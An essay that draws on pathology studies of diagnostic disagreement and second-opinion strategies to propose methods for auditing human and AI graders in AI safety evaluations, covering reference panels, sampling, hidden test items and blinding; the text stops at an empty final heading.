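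Expert panels cannot always agree on a grade. In *Delphi*, a study of transplant pathology, at least 70% of panellists agreed on 28 of 37 cases, leaving nine without a consensus. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* (El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues, 2025), 13 British and Irish breast experts reviewed ten difficult biopsies and then discussed them in two online meetings. They found consensus difficult when the abnormality did not fit the classical definition. A panel that must keep talking until everyone agrees will produce a reference grade even for cases like these. An auditor should instead let the panel record "no consensus" and report those items separately.

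### How the pathologists did

The 115 participants made 6,900 readings. They had no time limit, and the team gave them no standard definitions of the categories.

| Reference diagnosis | Readings | Matched | Over-graded | Under-graded | Panel members' first readings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 2,070 | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
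| DCIS | 2,097 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All | 6,900 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 90.3% |

The last column makes the panel look better than it is, because its members helped write the answers. Before the meetings, two panel members picked at random would have agreed on at most 83% of the cases.

The discordant readings were spread across many pathologists and many slides. Caseload and workplace made some difference. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week matched the reference 72% of the time, against 80% for those who read 20 or more. The figure was 74% for pathologists with no academic affiliation and 81% for those whose main job was at an academic centre. It was 74% in practices with fewer than ten pathologists and 78% in larger ones. Elmore and colleagues describe these effects as small. If AI grading is similar, hiring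 more experienced graders would help a little, but they would still need to be tested.

### What does "misclassified" mean?

Some news outlets reported that as many as one in four biopsies were misdiagnosed, and many pathologists were angry. For *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration*, Halasey interviewed three critics, two of whom worked for diagnostics companies. They objected that participants saw one slide per case and could not order stains or ask a colleague. These limits are a good reason to doubt that the 75.3% describes ordinary practice. But the panel read the same slides, so the lack of other slides and stains does not explain why participants disagreed with the panel.

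David Dabbs, a hospital pathologist, made what is probably a better objection. When a needle biopsy is on the border between atypia and mild DCIS, a careful pathologist may deliberately choose atypia. The surgeon will remove the whole lesion either way, and the pathologist can then make the more serious diagnosis with much more tissue to examine. The study would count this as under-grading if the panel had chosen DCIS. The team acknowledges that it did not tell participants whether to consider how the patient would be managed.

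The same could happen in a safety evaluation. A biologist who knows that a median uplift grade of 2 could trigger new safeguards may give a borderline plan a 1 because she thinks the safeguards would be excessive. The instructions should tell graders to judge the response and leave the policy decision to others.

Kenneth Bloom, another of the critics, told Titus (2015) that the name of a lesion hardly matters if doctors agree on the treatment, and that he wouldn't call some of these differences disagreements. The study partly allows for this by merging two kinds of benign tissue that doctors usually manage the same way. An AI audit can likewise report how often a difference between grades would change a decision.

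Eric Walk, the third critic, pointed out that the study could not show who was right without the women's later outcomes, which the team had already conceded. The team did check whether the result depended on this particular panel. In 17 cases, the panel had disagreed at first and its final diagnosis differed from the participants' most common one. Using the participants' answer for those cases, or leaving them out, changed little. An unusual panel is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but the panel and the participants could share a mistake. In the study, "misclassified" means only that a reading differed from what three experts agreed on after discussing the same slide. Audits of AI graders should define the term just as narrowly.

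### From the test set to ordinary practice

Critics were right that the test set contained far too many hard cases to represent a pathologist's normal week. Elmore agreed in an interview, *Pathologists Often Disagree On Atypia or DCIS in Breast Biopsies*, that the "one in four" headlines were inaccurate for this reason. Her team later re-weighted the results to match the mix of diagnoses among American women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy. They estimated that an expert panel would confirm about 92% of diagnoses, while 4.6% would be too severe and 3.2% too mild.

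Re-weighting reduced the misclassification rate from 24.7% to about 8% and reversed the direction of the typical error. In the test set, pathologists under-graded more often than they over-graded. In practice they over-grade more often, because most biopsies are benign and a pathologist can only err upwards on those. An auditor who looked only at the raw test results would warn graders about under-grading, which is the less common error in practice.

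The reassuring average also hides how rarely the panel would confirm a diagnosis of atypia. According to The ASCO Post, the panel would downgrade 53.6% of the biopsies that pathologists call atypia, upgrade 8.6%, and confirm the other 38%.

### The same test on skin

Three pathologists independently read a skin biopsy taken from Elmore, and their diagnoses ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. She and another team then ran a similar study of moles and melanomas, *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), in which 187 pathologists each read 48 of 240 cases. The researchers grouped the diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would suggest. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again in a different order, without knowing they were repeats.

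| Class | Share of test set | Share in practice | Matched the panel | Same reader chose the class again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary mole or mild atypia | 10% | 83.1% | 92% | 77% |
| II: moderate atypia | 15% | 8.3% | 25% | 35% |
| III: severe atypia or melanoma in situ | 25% | 4.5% | 40% | 60% |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 24% | 2.2% | 43% | 63% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 25% | 1.9% | 72% | 83% |

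Across the whole test set, only 52% of readings matched the panel. To estimate the figure for practice, multiply each class's match rate by its share in practice and add the results:

(0.831 × 0.92) + (0.083 × 0.25) + (0.045 × 0.40) + (0.022 × 0.43) + (0.019 × 0.72) = 0.83

The calculation assumes that the test cases in each class resemble the cases in that class in practice. It also requires an accurate share for each class. The shares here came from diagnoses recorded in a large health plan, and those diagnoses presumably contain some of the errors the study was designed to measure.

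Pathologists disagreed with their own earlier class on 33% of slides and with another pathologist's on 45%. Much of the apparent disagreement between pathologists may therefore come from each one's own inconsistency. The team also tried three reference diagnoses: the panel's, the most common answer among the 74 participants with specialist skin training or certification, and the most common answer among all participants. With all three, more than 40% of readings in each of the three middle classes disagreed with the reference. Once the grades are in, an AI audit can also compare them against several references with little extra work.

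### Sampling AI responses

An auditor building an AI test set should first define the live work it should represent, such as a particular model's replies to users who mention suicide. One grader, or an autograder (an AI model used to score another model's outputs), can give each reply a provisional grade. The auditor then groups the replies by provisional grade, topic and model, and draws at random from each group, sampling more heavily from groups near the decision threshold. The auditor must record how likely each reply was to be chosen. If the auditor takes one in 100 of the apparently safe replies and one in two of the borderline ones, each apparently safe reply should count 100 times and each borderline one twice when estimating performance on live work.

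Suppose the final test set has 80 safe replies, 80 borderline ones and 40 dangerous ones, each typical of its class. A psychiatrist matches the reference on 95%, 55% and 90% of them, for a raw score of 78%. If live replies are 90% safe, 8% borderline and 2% dangerous, her estimated score on live work is 92%. The audit should report this figure along with the 55%, because the safety conclusion may depend on the borderline cases. It should also give a margin of error. The 92% depends mostly on the 80 safe replies, of which she misgraded only four, so two or three more mistakes there would lower it by about two or three percentage points.

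*A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* (2026) proposes a similar plan, with a stratified sample of real, expert-simulated and stress-test scenarios, balanced between ordinary cases, high-risk cases and likely false alarms. At least two people would label each scenario without seeing the model's predictions, and experts would settle disagreements that concern safety.

Other teams have instead dropped the cases on which experts disagree. For *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely AI agents plan computer tasks, two annotators reviewed 216 records of agents at work. The team dropped the six on which the annotators disagreed because these had no unambiguous label. Losing six records hardly matters, but the same rule would have removed 60 of the 240 breast cases, more than half of them atypia. Pathologists would have looked much more accurate on the remaining slides.

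Clear-cut cases can also make a grader look better than it is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), an AI judge almost perfectly separated conversations built to be high-risk from those built to be low-risk. But when 27 clinicians rated single chatbot turns for concerning behaviour, the single-rater ICC was only 0.31. These results can't be compared directly, because the first measures how well software separated two groups of conversations and the second measures how much clinicians agreed. Still, a test made only of obvious cases would probably miss most of the clinicians' disagreement.

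### Reference grades for AI responses

Safety researchers already use expert labels as reference grades. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unsafe content in models' written reasoning, three experts practised on 50 separate items, and discussion raised their agreement (kappa) from 0.71 to 0.80. On the real test set kappa was 0.75, which the team considered high enough to treat the labels as a gold standard. But Oster and colleagues warn that experts can agree and still be wrong.

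A stricter procedure would borrow more from the Delphi method. At least three experts from outside the group being tested would grade each item privately and write down their reasons. They would then read one another's reasons anonymously and grade the item again. They would meet to discuss only the items still in dispute, and the auditor would keep a record of every vote. The experts should also have more time and information than ordinary graders, including any laboratory results that can be obtained safely.

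People who wrote the test items should not help grade them. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated an open-source safety evaluation, partly followed this principle. One of its six clinicians had helped design the simulated users and knew how much suicide risk each was meant to show, so the researchers excluded that clinician's ratings of the users' risk and realism.

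The same study shows another way to get reference grades, which is to build the answer into the item. The researchers told an AI model to play a user at a given level of risk, then checked whether clinicians recognised that level. A mismatch could mean that the clinician made a mistake or that the model played the role badly, so the intended level is not a perfect reference either. In biology, an auditor could take a harmless laboratory protocol that is known to work, insert a flaw known to ruin it, and see whether graders find the flaw. This would test how well they spot critical failures, but not how well they judge uplift.

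Expert panels are harder to assemble for AI safety evaluations than for breast pathology. If only a dozen people are qualified to grade a weapons-related plan, putting the best three on the reference panel leaves nine to do the grading. A test set can include a red-teaming session only as a transcript, so it does not test how well an expert questions the model.

### Hiding and retiring test items

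People may behave differently when they know they are being tested. Oster and colleagues note that clinicians may give the answer they think is expected, and that their performance on test sets may not match that in practice. External quality assessment, which a later section covers, has the same problem when readers know which cases are tests. Ideally, pathologists would receive test cases as part of their normal work without knowing which they were, but the breast and skin teams both considered this impractical with so many cases and so many separate practices.

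Hiding test items among live work should be much easier with AI responses, because graders often work through a queue on a screen and a stored reply can look exactly like a new one. A limited search found no published safety evaluation that hides items with reference grades this way. The closest was *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training AI safety filters. Two or three times a week, project leads re-checked a random 15 of every 100 items completed by annotators and sent back corrections with brief explanations. This is a useful check on live work, but the leads judged the items afterwards instead of comparing the annotators' answers with grades that a panel had already set.

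Hidden test items need not take much of the graders' time. Suppose an expert grades 40 replies a day and one in 20 is a test item. In six weeks she will grade 60 test items, enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within about ten percentage points. Graders should know that the queue contains test items, but not which ones. The items must also resemble the rest of the queue. A reply in last year's style would stand out, and if every test item were borderline, graders might learn to take extra care with difficult replies. Hiding items works less well for long plans, because an uplift trial may produce only a few dozen plans and graders may know how many to expect.

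Test items can also become unusable. Participants in the breast study later took a teaching programme that compared their readings with the panel's, which was good for the pathologists but made those slides unsuitable for testing them again. An auditor should retire an item for any grader who has learned its reference grade, and for everyone once the item and its grade are public. The auditor should also keep items out of the training data of any autograder they will check with the test set. The plan in *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support* includes freezing the test set, recording a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes, and never reusing the items for training.

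Replacing the whole set at once would make it hard to tell whether graders had improved or the new items were easier. It is better to replace perhaps a quarter of the items at a time and compare scores on those that remain. Some of those items will need new reference grades, because a response that deserved an uplift grade of 2 last year may deserve a 1 once the same information is in a textbook.

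## Choosing which cases get a second reader

A test set measures how well graders perform, but it does not correct the grades they give to live work. For that, another expert has to examine live cases, and there are rarely enough experts to examine them all. In one survey, US laboratories had a second pathologist review 6.6% of tissue cases before the report went out, according to Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*. A department can choose those cases in several ways:

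- Every case, or every case of a broad type. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* (1995) describes a department where a second pathologist reviewed all 2,694 diagnostic biopsies in a six-month period, 55% of the caseload, before the final reports went out.
- A random sample, in which every case has the same chance of review.
- Named categories. About two-thirds of US laboratories have a policy on second review, and most of those policies cover new diagnoses of invasive cancer.
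- Cases that the first reader finds hard.
- Cases from readers with less experience.

### Simulating second opinions

Elmore and colleagues compared 12 such rules. They used 6,900 independent readings they already had from the Breast Pathology Study to work out what would have happened if one participant had reviewed another's case.

For each slide, they took every possible trio of pathologists who had read it, in every order. The first pathologist made the initial diagnosis and the second reviewed it. If they agreed, their diagnosis was final. If they disagreed, the third pathologist's reading was also used, and the majority diagnosis was final. If all three differed, the final diagnosis was the middle one in severity. Under a selective rule, the second and third readings counted only if the first met some condition, such as a diagnosis of invasive cancer.

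A slide with n readers gives n × (n − 1) × (n − 2) ordered trios. The four sets of 60 slides had 29, 27, 30 and 29 readers, so each slide gave 21,924 trios in the first and last sets, 17,550 in the second and 24,360 in the third. The total for all 240 slides is 5,145,480 trios.

Using every trio means the results do not depend on who happened to review whom. But the five million trios reuse the same 6,900 readings, so they contain much less information than five million separate opinions would. The team therefore calculated its margins of error by resampling the pathologists 1,000 times.

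Nine of the rules applied to all the pathologists. One of these sent every case for review. Three depended on the first diagnosis (invasive cancer; DCIS or invasive cancer; atypia or anything worse), two on whether the first reader called the case borderline or difficult, and three on whether that reader wanted a second opinion, laboratory policy would require one, or either was true. The other three rules sent every case for review but varied the readers' experience. Pathologists who read at least ten breast biopsies a week counted as high-volume, and 40 did.

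| Rule | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| One reader, no review | 24.7% |
| Review if the first diagnosis is invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Six other selective rules | Between 19.2% and 23.9% |
| Review if the first reader wants it or policy requires it | 19.2% |
| Review every case | 18.1% |
| One low-volume reader, no review | 26.4% |
| One high-volume reader, no review | 21.5% |
| Review every case, high-volume readers throughout | 14.3% |

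Reviewing every case reduced over-grading from 9.9% to 6.0% and under-grading from 14.8% to 12.1%. It also made the diagnosis depend less on who read the slide. Two single readers agreed on 70.4% of slides (kappa 0.58), while two final diagnoses after review agreed on 79.3% (kappa 0.71).

A second read helped more than experience did. High-volume pathologists reading alone misclassified 21.5% of cases, compared with 18.1% for ordinary readers with review. Combining experience with a second read gave the lowest misclassification rate, 14.3%, though the 95% interval is wide (10.9% to 18.0%). The largest improvement came when high-volume pathologists reviewed the cases of low-volume colleagues.

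Letting the first reader ask for help also worked well. Reviewing only the cases where the first reader wanted a second opinion or laboratory policy required one achieved 5.5 of the 6.6 percentage points gained by reviewing everything. The pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, and for 71% of those their laboratory's policy would not have required one. An AI developer could easily copy this by adding a box to the grading form for "I would like a second opinion on this response".

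None of the rules helped much with atypia, the hardest category. A single reader misclassified 52.2% of atypia slides, and the figure stayed above 34% under every rule. Even that improvement depends partly on how the simulation settled disagreements. On 12.0% of atypia readings, all three pathologists gave different diagnoses, and the simulation took the middle one. The middle diagnosis is usually atypia in these cases, so the trio is counted as correct even though no two of them agreed. For the atypia slide described earlier, counting three-way splits as atypia raises the trio's match rate from 47% to 65%. An audit that takes the middle grade should report how often all three graders gave different grades.

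### Reviewing only the gravest diagnosis

Reviewing only invasive diagnoses is the most common second-reader policy in US laboratories, and it was the only one of the 12 policies that brought no statistically significant improvement. Pathologists already recognise invasive cancer reliably, so a second reader rarely has anything to correct. The first two readers disagreed on 3.7% of invasive cancers, compared with 55.9% of atypia slides.

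Elmore and colleagues caution that the policy still has value, because treatment for invasive cancer is risky and even a rare mistake can do great harm. The value of a second read depends on the chance of a mistake and the damage it would do. By that standard, reviewing invasive diagnoses may well be justified, but it is a poor choice as the only form of review.

The same approach worked less well for skin lesions. In *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues (2019) ran a similar simulation with the 187 pathologists who had read the moles and melanomas described in the previous section. Class V, the most serious, is thicker invasive melanoma.

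| | No review | Review if the first diagnosis is class V | Review every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slides, over-graded | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| All slides, under-graded | 41.6% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| All slides, misclassified | 47.9% | 48.0% | 44.8% |
| Class V slides, misclassified | 27.9% | 33.6% | 26.0% |

Reviewing only class V diagnoses made pathologists' results on class V melanomas worse. If the first reader correctly calls a melanoma class V, a second and third reader can outvote that diagnosis by both choosing a lower class. But if the first reader wrongly calls it class III, nobody looks at it again. This kind of review can therefore only lower a diagnosis. It removes some over-grading and adds some under-grading, and with lesions this difficult the two roughly cancelled out. Extending the review to all invasive melanomas, or to melanoma in situ as well, left the overall rate at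 48.5%.

If a developer double-checks only the responses graded dangerous, every correction will make the model look safer, even if nobody intended that. This is a serious risk in AI safety evaluations because a dangerous grade is alarming and may delay a release, so it seems natural to check it again. When an evaluation has a threshold, such as Anthropic's median uplift grade of 2, the developer should send grades on both sides of it for review.

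Reviewing a broader category of diagnoses can still miss some errors. When breast pathologists' diagnoses of atypia, DCIS and invasive cancer all went for review, over-grading of benign slides fell from 12.9% to 6.0%, which would spare many women needless worry or surgery. But the rule never sends benign diagnoses for review, so it cannot catch DCIS that the first reader called benign.

### Why confident readings improved too

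A second reader may help even when the first grader feels sure. Elmore and colleagues looked separately at readings that the first pathologist had not marked as borderline, difficult or in need of a second opinion. These were right more often to begin with than the marked readings. Review still made them more accurate, though it helped the marked readings more.

Part of the explanation is that people cannot doubt something they have not noticed. Two of the study's three panel members missed the tiny spot of invasion, so it would not have made them unsure. A biologist who overlooks the one workable step in a laboratory plan will likewise pass the plan with confidence.

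Simple probability also plays a part. Suppose three readers choose between two categories, and each is independently right with probability p. The chance that the majority is right is:

3p² − 2p³

If p is 0.90, the majority is right 97% of the time, so review removes most of the errors on easy cases. If p is 0.48, the majority is right only 47% of the time. Review improves accuracy on cases that most readers would get right, whether or not the first reader felt sure, and slightly lowers it on cases that most would get wrong. The formula only approximates the breast study, which had four categories, but it helps explain why accuracy on atypia improved so little.

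A box that graders can tick to request a second opinion is a good way to find doubtful grades, but it should not be the only way to select grades for review.

### Is routine review worthwhile?

In the College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026), an expert panel strongly recommends that pathologists develop procedures for reviewing cases to detect disagreements and possible errors, and that they review cases in time to benefit the patient. The panel counts a review as timely if pathologists finish it, and make any correction, before treatment starts. It prefers review before the diagnosis is final. For an AI developer, the equivalent deadline is the decision to release the model. Second reads that arrive a month after that decision may improve the next evaluation, but users will already have the model.

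The panel reports error rates from 0.1% to 10.0%, depending on the method of review and the type of case. Because the range is so wide, none of these figures should be quoted without its method. How an error is defined matters as much as which cases are reviewed. In the guideline's methods supplement, Dintzis, Raab and colleagues (2026) list a study in which experts at a referral centre re-read 502 breast biopsies. The experts disagreed with the original report on 20.7% and rated the disagreement as major on 8.0%, but only 3% of the patients are known to have had a change in treatment. The true figure may be higher, because the centre lost track of most of the patients with major disagreements. An AI audit could also produce three figures this different from one set of second reads.

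The panel rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate, which may be too high. Of the 52 studies behind the first recommendation, 40 were retrospective and observational, and Dintzis and colleagues judged the overall risk of bias to be serious. They also acknowledged that review adds work, can delay reports and may cause friction between colleagues.

In *Pathologists can get it right the first time* (2021), Varma, McCluggage and two other British pathologists argue against the growing habit of routinely reviewing slides, either when the first pathologist reports them or before a team meeting. They consider this poor value for money and think it could even increase the risk of error. They accept that a pathologist should get a second opinion on a difficult case, but they would rather prevent mistakes by having pathologists specialise, and limit double reporting to selected cases.

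The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the College asks laboratories for documented procedures that suit their own practice, not for a second reading of every case. The simulations give each side some support. Reviewing every case reduced misclassification in both breast and skin, which counts against the idea that routine review adds error overall. But reviewing only class V skin diagnoses added errors on the most dangerous lesions. Varma and colleagues also have a good case for specialisation, at least in skin. General pathologists misclassified 66.2% of early invasive melanomas, compared with 43.5% for those with specialist skin training or certification. Reviewing every case with the whole mix of readers reduced misclassification of these melanomas only from 57.2% to 52.4%.

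Neither simulation can show whether people take less care when they expect a colleague to check their work, because the first readers had no such colleague. Nor can either show whether a tired reviewer who already knows the first diagnosis would simply approve it. Both effects could make real review less useful than simulated review. Elmore and colleagues suspect that second opinions improve patients' outcomes, but they did not measure those outcomes.

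British practice has long been selective. In 2009, Helliwell and Allen warned that reviewing all new diagnoses of malignancy might not be warranted, since reviewers find very few errors in some cancers. They thought it might be more important to review certain biopsies that the first pathologist had called negative. If resources allowed, they recommended double reporting for only a few diagnoses that are notoriously hard to grade, such as abnormal moles and melanoma. Otherwise, they wanted each department to audit its own cases to find out where a second read was useful.

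England's current guidance on reporting tissue from bowel screening, *Bowel cancer screening* (2024), is similarly narrow. Two pathologists accredited by the screening programme must report every pT1 cancer, the earliest invasive stage. The stated aim is to minimise overdiagnosis, which is sensible because reviewing positive diagnoses can correct only that kind of error. The programme does not require double reporting of high-grade dysplasia, a more severe precancerous change, but pathologists should discuss a case with a colleague when they are unsure of the grade. Newcomers should do so more readily until they gain experience.

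### What second reads cost

If the first two readers disagree on 30% of slides, as they did in the breast study, reviewing 100 cases takes 100 second readings and about 30 third readings. On that test set, the extra 130 readings would correct a net 6.6 diagnoses, or about one for every 20.

Ordinary caseloads contain fewer errors to find. *Second opinion strategies in breast pathology* (2018) modelled a year of US breast biopsies and the care that followed, using the same pathologists' readings. In the model, reviewing every biopsy raised the share of diagnoses that matched the reference from 92.2% to 95.1%, or about one additional correct diagnosis for every 34 second reads, not counting any third reads.

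Review could still pay for itself. The cheapest of the model's nine strategies was to review every first diagnosis of atypia, DCIS or invasive cancer. It reduced over-treatment from 4.7% to 1.8% and the total cost of care from $6.049 billion to $5.907 billion, a saving of $142 million. Reviewing every biopsy produced the lowest rate of under-treatment, 2.6%. The model may undervalue second reads of benign diagnoses, because it covered only 12 months of costs and a missed lesion may not become expensive until later.

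AI developers would have to calculate how much expert time each additional correct grade takes in their own evaluations. If second reads are as productive as in ordinary breast pathology and a psychiatrist takes five minutes to grade a reply, one additional correct grade takes just under three hours of psychiatrists' time. At the same rate, if a virologist takes three hours to grade a laboratory plan, it takes about 100 hours. But each plan may matter far more to the release decision, and there are fewer plans to grade. The trial described earlier, of Mythos Preview and an older model, had 22 participants. With so few protocols, sampling makes little sense, and every protocol should get at least two independent grades.

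### Random and targeted samples

When there are too many responses to grade twice, the auditor has to choose between looking for errors and measuring how common they are. A 2008 study by Stephen Raab and colleagues tried both at one American institution, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality summarises the results in *Focused review is more effective than random review in discovering errors*.

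| | Random review | Focused review |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nearly 7,500 over five years | 380 over one year, from five difficult specialties |
| Errors | 195 (2.6%) | 50 (13.2%) |
| Major errors | 27 (0.4%) | 12 (3.2%) |

Pathologists found a major error in about one in 280 randomly chosen cases and one in 32 cases chosen for focused review. The comparison is not quite fair, because the focused review came later and reviewers may look harder when they expect errors. Even so, targeted review is clearly the better choice when the main aim is to find errors.

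But the institution could not have used the focused review to estimate its overall error rate. The 13.2% rate came from five specialties it chose because they were difficult, and was five times the rate in the random sample. Reviewing more cases in those specialties would only have made the estimate for them more precise. Random review also guards against choosing the wrong targets. The major-error rate was 6.0% in one of the five specialties and zero in two others, so the institution was only partly right about where the serious errors were.

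In cervical cancer screening in the United States, before the results go out, a second qualified person must re-screen at least 10% of the smears that a screener has called negative. The selection includes both randomly chosen smears and smears from women at higher risk, and the screeners should not know in advance which ones will be selected.

### A plan for 1,000 graded responses

Suppose psychiatrists have graded 1,000 of a model's replies to users who mention suicide, with one psychiatrist per reply. They rated 900 safe, 80 borderline and 20 dangerous, and the developer can pay for 320 second reads.

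The auditor waits until all the first grades are in, then draws 200 of the 1,000 replies at random, ignoring the grade, the grader and any request for a second opinion. From the rest, the auditor selects every borderline and dangerous reply. That leaves money for 40 more safe replies. The auditor starts with those whose graders asked for a second opinion, then takes some from the newest graders. All 320 go into one shuffled queue so that the second readers cannot tell why they are seeing a particular reply. The results might look like this:

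| First grade | Replies | Random second reads | Disagreements | Targeted second reads | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 900 | 180 | 5 | 40 | 4 |
| Borderline | 80 | 16 | 5 | 64 | 19 |
| Dangerous | 20 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 120 | 24 |

In the random portion, 11 of 200 cases are discordant, or 5.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. The rate is 20% in the targeted portion and 11% across all 320 cases. Only the 5.5% figure estimates the discordance rate for the whole batch, and it measures disagreement rather than error.

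The targeted reads can still improve the estimate if the auditor combines them properly with the random sample. Second readers have seen all the borderline and dangerous replies, so the auditor knows they disagreed on 24 borderline replies and 2 dangerous ones, and needs to estimate only the disagreements on safe ones. In the random sample, second readers disagreed with 5 of 180 safe grades, which suggests about 25 disagreements among all 900. The estimated total is then 51 disagreements, or 5.1%, and the interval narrows to about 4% to 8%. The auditor leaves the 40 targeted safe replies out of this calculation because they were more doubtful than most.

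These figures also show why the safe grades need checking. Second readers disagreed with only 2.8% of them, against 30% of the borderline grades, but there are so many more safe replies that both groups contain about the same number of disagreements. A second reader who disagrees with a safe grade always rates the reply as more dangerous. If the auditor had re-read only the 20 dangerous replies, the count of dangerous replies could have fallen but not risen. A second reader would probably dispute about 16 of the grades on the 680 safe replies that nobody has re-read, and the audit report should include that number too.

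Finding no mistakes in a random one-in-five sample of the safe replies would not show that all the safe grades were right, because each reply has an 80% chance of being left out. If 13 of the 900 safe grades were wrong, the sample would still have about a 5% chance (0.8 to the power of 13) of containing none of them. If even one reply wrongly graded safe would be unacceptable, someone has to read all 900 again.

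The split between 200 random and 120 targeted reads is only a starting point. Halving the margin of error on the random estimate takes roughly four times as many random reads, so a developer that already has a good estimate may prefer to use more reads to find errors. After each round, the auditor can move targeted reads away from topics where second readers found no errors. The random reads should continue, because a new model may fail in ways nobody has thought to target.

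There seems to be no published comparison of such rules for AI graders, but a developer could run one on its own staff. If ten experts independently grade the same 100 responses from a test set, each response yields 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered trios of graders. The developer could repeat the breast simulation on those 72,000 trios and see which rule removes the most errors per hour of expert time. With only ten experts the answer would be rough, and a test set full of borderline responses would exaggerate the benefit unless the developer re-weighted the results to match the mix of responses in live work.

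## Carrying out the second read and settling disagreements

After an auditor chooses which responses to have reread, someone has to decide what the second expert may know about them. In hospitals, second readers usually learn the first reader's conclusion. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, asked skin pathologists how they give second opinions. Most said they look at the slides first but read the earlier opinion before finalizing their own.

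### How a visible answer sways the second reader

A randomised trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), measured how much that earlier opinion matters. The 149 participants each read 18 moles and melanomas without seeing an earlier diagnosis. At least a year later, they read the same slides again. For a random subset of cases, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis. For the remaining cases, the researchers told participants that no earlier diagnosis was available. The trial needed this control because pathologists often change their diagnosis of a slide without prompting.

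Participants were 1.52 times as likely to upgrade a case if they saw a more severe diagnosis than if they saw none, and 1.38 times as likely to downgrade it if they saw a less severe one. The trends were similar among participants who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all, so a grader's assurance that she can ignore a colleague's answer does not protect against this bias.

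The earlier diagnoses also led participants to change correct answers. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, seeing a more severe earlier diagnosis raised the chance that participants would upgrade their own by 96% when their first reading had been correct and by 46% when it had been wrong, though the margins of error overlap. Elmore, one of the researchers, told UCLA Health that second readers should not see the first opinion if the goal is an independent opinion.

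Yet Kerr and colleagues found that blinding made almost no difference to accuracy. Using 100 skin biopsies, 20 from each of the five classes described earlier, they compared two ways of having three pathologists read each one. In one, all three worked blind. In the other, the second saw the first's diagnosis and the third saw both. The final diagnosis was the one most of them gave or, if all three differed, the middle one.

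| | One reader | Three blinded readers | Three unblinded readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matched the reference | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose different classes | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Unanimous, among wrong final diagnoses | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |

These results are compatible with the trial's. The trial showed participants only diagnoses that contradicted their own earlier ones. The unblinded trios saw whatever the previous pathologists had written, which was right about two-thirds of the time, so deferring to it probably corrected about as many diagnoses as it made wrong.

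Blinding makes agreement among readers better evidence that their verdict is correct. Based on the figures in the table, roughly 12% of unanimous verdicts from blinded trios were wrong, compared with 15% of those from unblinded trios. Unblinded third readers were also more confident when they agreed with both earlier readers. For one thick invasive melanoma, two of the 16 unblinded trios unanimously chose class III, which was two classes too low.

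A much larger study of breast X-rays shows how false agreement can keep a doubtful decision from being checked. In English screening, two readers examine each woman's mammogram and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,119,191 women's results in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, a second reader who could see that decision also recalled her about 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a blinded second reader. When the first reader did not recall her, the second did so 2.3% of the time either way. Disagreements went to arbitration, but at many centres agreed recalls did not, so a second reader who went along with a doubtful recall left no one else to question it.

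Among women whom the centres recalled, 22.1% had cancer when the second reader was blinded and 20.6% when not. Blinding may not explain this difference, because the first readers, who could not see anyone else's decision, also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded. This suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

An audit should keep the second grader blind to the first grade. An unblinded second read may correct just as many grades, but it cannot measure how reliable the graders are.

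### Evidence about the case and opinions about it

Second readers still need enough information to judge the case. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists agreed completely on the diagnosis of 36 of 99 skin lesions when they saw only the slides, and on 51 when they also had clinical information. But the number of lesions that the panel as a whole called melanoma rose only from 34 to 36. The information seems mostly to have led dissenters to adopt the diagnosis that the panel already favoured.

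Context can also change a second reader's diagnosis. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists re-read 121 lesions as part of a team that had the clinical findings and magnified images of the skin. They disagreed with the original diagnosis on 68, or 56%. Five diagnoses changed from benign mole to melanoma, and the skin images had already suggested something abnormal in all five. The specialists were experienced as well as better informed, so the disagreements can't be attributed to context alone.

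The second reader should have the evidence about a lesion, such as the patient's age and a photograph of the mole, from the start. She should see a colleague's diagnosis only later, if at all, because it is an opinion based on evidence she can examine for herself. Some documents mix evidence and opinion. For example, an expert writing notes on a red-teaming session may explain an obscure technical term and also remark that the model's plan would work.

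When a document mixes evidence and opinion, the grader can answer twice. *Comparison of histopathology to gene expression profiling* used this method with pathologists trying to identify where in the body a cancer had started. Each recorded a diagnosis and a level of confidence from the basic slide, then again after each round of extra stains they ordered. They had 24 hours to change the final diagnosis before the case closed. An AI grader could score the transcript, lock that score, read the notes and score the transcript again. The auditor could then see how much the notes changed the score.

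### Blinding an AI grader

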